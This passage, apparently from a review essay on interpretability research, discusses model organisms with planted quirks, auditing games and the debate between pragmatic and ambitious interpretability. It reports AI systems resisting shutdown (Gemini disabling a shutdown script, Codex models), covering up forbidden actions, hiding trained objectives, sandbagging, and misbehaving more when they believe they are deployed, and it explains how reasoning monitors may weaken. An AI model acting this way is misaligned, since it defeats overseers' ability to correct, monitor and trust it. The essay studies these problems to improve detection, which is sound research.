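Traces can also appear in what a model writes. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) examined smaller Qwen versions of AuditBench's document-trained models, without the prompt that calls them PRISM-4. Of 18,584 responses, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. In a sample of these responses, 41% answered prompts unrelated to AI. For instance, when asked what had inspired the author of a book, the flattery model replied that it was PRISM-4's way of communicating.

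An investigator can exploit this. In a comment on the Arcadia Alignment post, independent researchers described a tool that generates many responses and picks out those to which the planted-behaviour model assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does. They reported an average detection rate of 73% on the AuditBench models, better than any tool Sheshadri and colleagues had tested. They don't regard the result as good news for auditing, because a future deceptive model would not leak its training documents in this way.

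### The same behaviour from different training

Tools could find some behaviours more easily than others simply because those behaviours are stronger. A model that brings up submarines in every conversation about war is easier to catch than one that does so half the time. If training on documents produces a stronger behaviour than training on transcripts, a comparison between the two may only measure that difference in strength.

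Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 small models, each with one of three quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turns to the military. To train in the quirks, they used transcripts, documents and preference training, each with and without unrelated data. For a more realistic version, they repeated the preference stage of a model's original training with some of the data changed to include the quirk, so the quirk had no separate training stage. This was possible because OLMo, one of the two models they started from, has public training data.

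To match the behaviour, they measured

expression rate = responses that show the quirk / responses to prompts that should trigger it

They then adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until the different versions of each quirk appeared at similar rates. On new prompts, nearly all the rates were within six percentage points of the rate for the more realistic version. The researchers also checked that the quirk seldom appeared on unrelated prompts, where the trained models showed it 0.14% of the time on average. Finally, they had a language model look for the quirk in ordinary responses. It detected the quirk too well in the OLMo models that had learned about submarines from documents, so the researchers left those models out of the main results.

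They also trained 96 students by distillation, matching each student's expression rate to its teacher's. Each student had a different base model from its teacher, because a student that shares its teacher's base model can pick up traits through hidden patterns in the data.

Even after this matching, activation oracles were far better at finding the quirk in some models than in others. The oracle saw activations from prompts unrelated to the quirk, and an investigator who didn't know the quirk tried to work it out from the oracle's answers:

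| Models | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, quirk included in the original preference stage | 10.8% |
| Distilled, all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distilled, teacher learned from transcripts | 28.9% |
| Distilled, teacher learned from documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled, teacher learned from preferences | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that training on stylistically unnatural text makes the directly trained models easier to interpret. A student is instead trained only on its teacher's responses, which express the quirk in the teacher's normal style.

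However, the training method that gave the most readable model for one quirk often did not do so for another, and changing the base model sometimes changed the ranking too. Repeating the cake training with the data in a different order made little difference, so chance probably doesn't explain the variation. The methods for reading the models worked best when researchers could compare a model with a version that lacked the quirk, but many frontier models have no natural version to compare with.

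Models matched on how often they show a quirk can still differ in how they show it. The matching also doesn't tell us which model is most like a natural case. Distilled models make harder tests, but those tests may be harder than the real problem.

### Should researchers mix in unrelated data?

Minder and colleagues recommended mixing as much unrelated text as possible into the training, so that the examples no longer share a subject. In their experiments, adding even one unrelated text for every ten about the planted facts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, their agent could no longer reliably identify the subject of the training.

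Szablewski and colleagues also used equal amounts but got a different result. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo models, mixing made the quirk substantially harder to find in two cases and substantially easier in two, and it made almost no difference in the other four.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each study held constant. Minder and colleagues added other text while keeping the number of documents about the planted facts the same, and in one of their three models this also made the facts take hold less firmly. Some of the fall in readability could therefore reflect a weaker behaviour, a possibility that Szablewski and colleagues ruled out in their own experiments by adjusting the training. The two groups also used different methods to read the models, and Minder and colleagues tested mixing only on models trained with documents. Mixing may well remove the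 trace they found without hiding the behaviour from other methods.

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) advise against routinely adding chat data because it can create new oddities. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to show three medical biases, such as choosing aggressive treatment whenever a patient is young. In all six comparisons, adding chat data made the model's written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's. With one dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning came out as bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original.

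### Keeping the rest of the model normal

Wang, Bau and Wallace think researchers should check that a model trained to show a planted behaviour also keeps the original model's general abilities, and that its writing and activations look normal on unrelated prompts. They describe an earlier model that had learned a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. Its training had rewarded only the single word "yes" or "no", and when asked to explain a decision it gave no reasons. A researcher might conclude that asking for reasons doesn't reveal a hidden rule, when this model had lost the ability to give reasons.

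Besides leaving out chat data, they recommend preference training over imitation, because it did less damage to the model's medical knowledge for all three biases. They also recommend moving the trained model part of the way back towards the original by averaging the weights:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

The value of q sets how much of its extra training the model keeps, from none at q = 0 to all at q = 1. For one model with the age bias, lowering q to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before, but at 0.6 and below it became too weak. As q was lowered over the tested range, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's level. Some intermediate values of q were therefore useful, because the model kept the bias and recovered some of the accuracy it had lost.

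Planted behaviours are sometimes easier to detect in more normal models. Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 19 of the Lottery models using the logit lens, which converts activations partway through a model directly into token scores. They found that the quirk was easier to detect in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Among their own medical models, those with the race bias followed the same pattern, but the gender bias was harder to detect in models that had kept more of their chat ability. These are only correlations, but they suggest that some planted behaviours are hard to find because the training damaged the model, which would make a low detection rate misleading.

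People still disagree about how much damage is typical. Arcadia Alignment found that most of the released models it tested had less consistent preferences than the originals and were worse at following instructions. One commenter replied that some of this is intended, since a model trained to be poetic will be worse at following precise instructions. Another explained that the AuditBench team had trained its Qwen models without written reasoning, which probably accounts for the broken reasoning Arcadia Alignment saw in them.

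For now, Sheshadri et al. and Szablewski et al. both recommend testing every method on models built in several ways. This is sensible because nobody knows which kind most resembles a future frontier model. Testing this way would reveal whether a method works only on models trained in one way, though all the test models could still differ from future frontier models in the same way.

### How valid was the auditing game?

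The model from the auditing game can be judged by the same three kinds of validity that researchers use for animal models of disease.

A model trained to exploit a reward model's errors has good face validity as a test case. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues note that such exploitation is a known problem in frontier models and contributes to sycophancy. Their replication, built from Llama 3.3 70B, also resists attempts to expose it through conversation, as a competent deceiver presumably would.

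Its construct validity is less certain. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues tested how the behaviour generalised and concluded that the model had internalised its objective, which would make the objective more than a collection of separate habits. But researchers chose that objective beforehand and trained the model to conceal it, whereas a model outside the game would presumably learn to exploit a reward model because doing so earned rewards, and might hide this for reasons of its own. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which describes a later game with models trained to underperform on tests, raises the similar doubt that models outside the game might not represent what they are doing as deliberate underperformance.

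Nobody has established this model's predictive validity, which would require showing that methods that work on it also work on natural cases. According to Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, methods from the game informed later audits of Anthropic's production models. That shows the methods were practical, but a production audit has no known answer to check the result against. Even among models with planted behaviours, methods that work on one don't reliably work on another. Sparse autoencoders helped teams in the original game, but they gave little benefit overall in AuditBench, and so little usable signal in the Lottery study that the researchers left them out of the main results.

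### Why a known answer is still needed

Despite these problems, researchers have no good substitute for planted behaviour. If a method finds nothing in a frontier model, they can't tell whether there was nothing to find unless they know how often the method misses. This is also true of the natural language autoencoders in Anthropic's audits.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden behaviour. It runs an audit that never raises a false alarm, and the audit finds nothing. The chance that the model has a hidden behaviour is now

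0.1 × miss rate / (0.1 × miss rate + 0.9)

If the audit catches 51.3% of hidden behaviours, as the agent did on the easiest AuditBench models, the chance falls to about 5%. If it catches 22.2%, as the agent did on the hardest, the chance falls only to 8%. The developer needs models with planted behaviours to get a detection rate for the formula. Because the rate varies between kinds of model, the developer also has to decide which kind its own model resembles.

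The studies so far give limited help with that decision. Szablewski and colleagues used models with about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, and acknowledge that such models are probably too small for more sophisticated behaviour. They also changed only one stage of the original training, and expect a quirk introduced earlier to be harder to find. The main AuditBench results come from a single base model, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may have made all 56 models easier to audit than a model whose behaviour emerged more diffusely.

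Sycophancy would be a good case for testing how well planted behaviour represents natural behaviour, because ordinary chatbots already defer to users who are wrong. Researchers could check whether the tools that work best on planted deference also work best on natural deference. They could also plant deference in Llama-3.1-8B and see whether it depends on the same opinion heads that carry a user's view in the ordinary model. They can't yet make these comparisons for strategic deception, because it has too few clear natural examples.

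## Whether to study simple tasks or frontier models directly

Because findings from canonical tasks and models with planted behaviours may not carry over, interpretability researchers disagree about what to study. Some now work directly on safety problems in the most capable models they can use, and accept partial explanations. Others think that solving those problems reliably requires a much deeper understanding of networks, which is best gained from simple cases. Barez and colleagues call the first approach pragmatic interpretability and the second ambitious interpretability.

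### Starting from a safety problem

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had earlier worked out how a toy model does modular addition. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team changed course mainly because progress towards complete explanations had been disappointing and because newer models had begun to do things worth studying directly, such as recognising when they are being tested.

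The team starts with a goal it can't yet measure, such as detecting deception in future systems. It then chooses a proxy task, a measurable substitute that researchers can attempt with current models. For deception, the proxy task might be to catch a model that lies about having faked its software tests. Researchers try the simplest methods first, including rewording the prompt and reading the model's written reasoning, and use more elaborate ones only if those fail.

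In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it would be shut down before it finished a set of maths problems, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it did this because its instructions conflicted, although the behaviour looked like self-preservation. When the researchers added that shutting down took priority, Gemini always complied. They did not need to examine its activations to explain the behaviour.

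The explanation did not hold for every model. Palisade, a research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even after the same clarification. Findings from a frontier model are more relevant, but they may still apply only to that model.

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately a small number of features could reconstruct a model's activations. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a given error meant in practice. Practical tests were more informative. They showed that the team's prediction that probes built from these features would work better on unfamiliar data was mostly false. The team cut back the work, although it still considers autoencoders useful for finding things that nobody was looking for.

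Google DeepMind also advises against exploring toy models, GPT-2 small or models with planted behaviours in the hope of finding something generally useful, because researchers can too easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". It still recommends models with planted behaviours for testing whether a method can uncover a hidden goal.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. It had long aimed to break models down into understandable parts and describe how those parts produce behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has proved difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, and there has been better progress on tools that translate activations into text.

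One priority is monitoring. Developers catch many problems by reading what a model writes, and Lindsey worries that this will become less effective as models write down less of their thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Another priority is finding the causes of incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such incidents, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking", or what in its situation led it to act that way.

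The worry about monitoring weakens part of DeepMind's advice. Reading the written reasoning was enough to explain Gemini's behaviour, but it will explain less if models stop writing their reasoning down. It still makes sense to read the reasoning first because doing so takes little effort, but a transcript with nothing suspicious in it would be weaker evidence than before.

Anthropic already builds monitors on the new tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey does not present these tools as a solution. The team considers them too unreliable to be the main line of defence, and it continues basic research on how models think and how the effects of training generalise.

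Google DeepMind suggests about two weeks of open exploration, after which researchers should find a proxy task or move on. It says Lindsey's team follows its curiosity for longer and uses objective tests mainly as a final check. DeepMind's own leading example of pragmatic work came from this more exploratory approach. Lindsey's team steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards thinking it was in real use, to see what would happen, and the model's measured rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. DeepMind thinks Lindsey's team can work like this because it has good judgement and early access to new models. Even so, the example is better evidence for studying frontier models than for starting with a proxy task.

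### The case for understanding first

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied to DeepMind within days. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) gives two reasons for trying to understand networks fully. First, full understanding would make it easier to find out what a network is really doing, much as a programmer learns more by stepping through a program than by guessing at its faults from the output. Second, future systems may differ greatly from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

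Neither reason requires simple tasks. The argument for studying simple tasks is that general principles are easiest to find where little else is going on. The best examples are sodium channels in the squid and induction heads in two-layer models. Induction heads would have been much harder to pick out in a frontier model.

Induction heads have also had a practical use. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits their discovery with leading to better state space models, an alternative to transformers that updates a running summary of a text as it reads. The designers of one such model, H3, tested earlier state space models on small synthetic tasks like the one induction heads perform. Those models struggled to recall earlier tokens and compare them, so the designers added components to do this. A finding from toy models therefore helped people build something larger,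 although it made the models more capable rather than easier to trust.

One reader argued in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's way of choosing projects would steer people away from important discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Neither comment settles much, because people remember Newton but not the curious researchers who found nothing. DeepMind accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and reports that its team disagrees about how much of it to do.

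Researchers can also look for general principles in large models. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, supervised by DeepMind researchers, compared reasoning models with their base models. The biggest differences were at the starts of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model goes back to check its work. The base model could do this fairly well once someone had written "Wait" for it. They then let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This suggests that reasoning training partly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, a principle researchers could not have found in GPT-2 small.

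### Networks built to be readable

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself easier to understand. They trained small transformers in which most of the weights had to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections, and then removed everything that a particular task did not need. In one task, the model had to close a quoted string in Python code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit detects the opening mark, records whether it is single or double, and uses attention to copy that information to the end of the string. Across their tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

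Circuits this small are easier to explain in full than the one for IOI. Gao counts the work as part of the field's progress towards simpler circuits that more faithfully match what the network does.

Making a model sparser without making it larger reduces its capability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than any frontier model has. Google DeepMind sees no sign that methods for building readable models will become efficient enough for frontier models.

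If developers never deploy sparse models, the sparse model is only a stand-in for an ordinary one. Both may close quotation marks correctly but use different mechanisms, just as Adhikari's toy model and GPT-2 small do IOI differently. To rule this out, researchers would need to match activations across the two models and show that changing an activation in one has the same effect as changing its match in the other. Gao and colleagues have reported early results of this kind. Their tasks also have short, definite answers, so the work does not yet cover anything like flattery or deception.

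### Was a canonical example misleading?

Some of the field's strategy rests on an older canonical case, a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers took it as a leading example of superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If networks work this way, it makes sense to study features from a sparse autoencoder instead of single neurons.

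In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped pioneer the study of individual neurons, now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable, which Cammarata attributes to the network's design and the weak tools of the time. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data.

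Cammarata extends the conclusion to most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters, which has drawn more criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Researchers can also recognise a neuron's theme without knowing how the network uses it, so interpreting most neurons would not necessarily explain most of a model's behaviour.

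If Cammarata is right about InceptionV1, a peculiarity of one much-studied network would have helped persuade the field to put years of work into autoencoders. DeepMind sees the same risk in GPT-2 small. But Cammarata's claim would also weaken one of DeepMind's own arguments, because superposition is among the reasons DeepMind thinks complete reverse-engineering is out of reach. The evidence for superposition does not come from InceptionV1 alone, since researchers have also produced it in toy models. Whether it is common in frontier models is still disputed.

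### When a proxy task stops tracking its goal

A proxy task stands in for the behaviour researchers want to understand, as a rat stands in for a stroke patient. Barez and colleagues list how well proxies match what they stand in for among the field's open problems. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that does well on a benchmark by catching only written admissions such as "I should lie now".

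A proxy can also get worse without anyone changing it. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the lies that a model plans in writing and 20% of the others, and the benchmark contains only the written kind. If 10% of the lies in real use are unwritten, the detector catches

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%

If a later model plans 60% of its lies without writing anything down, the figure is

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 20% = 50%

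The benchmark score is 95% both times. Lindsey describes a shift towards reasoning that models do not write down. This shift could therefore weaken some proxies just as developers start to rely on them.

DeepMind advises researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal, and to change the proxy when it does, but it is less clear how they would notice. Doctors ran a trial and counted deaths to find out that suppressing extra heartbeats was a bad proxy for saving lives, whereas nobody can count how often a future model successfully deceives its developers.

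Researchers can partly check their proxy tasks against real incidents. When a model covers up a forbidden action, they can test whether the methods that did best on the proxies would have caught it. There were few such cases when DeepMind published its post, but there are more now. However, the known incidents are only those that somebody detected, so a method could pass this check and still miss the most skilful deception. Researchers can also use several proxies built in different ways. If two methods rank in the opposite order on two proxies, as they did on different kinds of planted-behaviour model, neither proxy is a safe basis for choosing between them.

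*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues more broadly that once researchers measure success by a practical score, they will pursue the score instead of understanding. It cites natural language autoencoders as a failure because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may be made up. These weaknesses are real, but the verdict is too harsh, since editing a description changed how often Opus 4.6 chose odd numbers.

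### What would change each side's mind

Gao counts it as progress when circuits become simpler and more faithful. Google DeepMind would judge the same work by whether it helps with a task, so it would give little weight to a smaller circuit for closing quotation marks. Neither side can therefore easily persuade the other with the kind of results it already produces.

They could still agree on some tests. DeepMind would welcome a complex method that beat simple ones on an important safety problem, and repeated wins would count against its pessimism. So far, complex methods have mostly not beaten simple ones. For example, sparse autoencoders were no better at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested than a direction calculated from a single pair of prompts.

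The case for the pragmatic programme would be much weaker if methods that worked on one generation of models regularly failed on the next. Gao's second reason implies that methods nobody understands will fail in this way. Developers release new models often enough to test this, provided researchers record beforehand which methods they expect to keep working.

Both sides also need to rule out explanations that would look convincing whatever the network was doing. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found apparent brain responses. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing each finding against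 explicit alternatives. If a circuit looked just as good in an untrained network, it would not be evidence that researchers understood the trained one, and testing it on a practical task would probably reveal this.

### Facts and time

The disagreement is partly about how networks work. DeepMind thinks they have some clear structure, which explains the successes so far, and a long tail of messy rules on which researchers have made little progress. Cammarata expects much more of the network to be readable. Experiments can help settle who is right, whether sparse models will become affordable, and whether the messy part matters for deception.

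Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives special weight to the possibility that AI with broadly human-level abilities will arrive in two to five years. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* agrees that timing is the issue, but expects the necessary tools to arrive before superintelligent models are widely used. Goodfire has an interest in that forecast because its business depends on such tools.

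A made-up calculation separates the two kinds of disagreement. Suppose a direct project is sure to reduce some risk by 1 unit within a year. An ambitious project takes eight years and has a 20% chance of success. If it succeeds before dangerous systems arrive, it reduces the risk by 10 units. With p as the chance that there are at least eight years left,

expected benefit of the ambitious project = 0.2 × 10 × p = 2p

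The ambitious project is better if p is above 0.5. Two researchers who agree on all the science could still choose differently because one puts p at 0.7 and the other at 0.3. But if the chance of success were only 5%, the expected benefit would be at most 0.5, and no amount of extra time would make the ambitious project better.

The best choice for one researcher also depends on what others are doing. DeepMind argued that the next researcher would usually do more good on a practical problem, not that everyone should abandon ambitious work. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that pragmatic interpretability had the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people, and DeepMind said it found it hard to tell whether ambitious work was overcrowded. Anthropic's team has since moved toward pragmatic work too, so the argument for adding another researcher to it is weaker than it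 was in December 2025.
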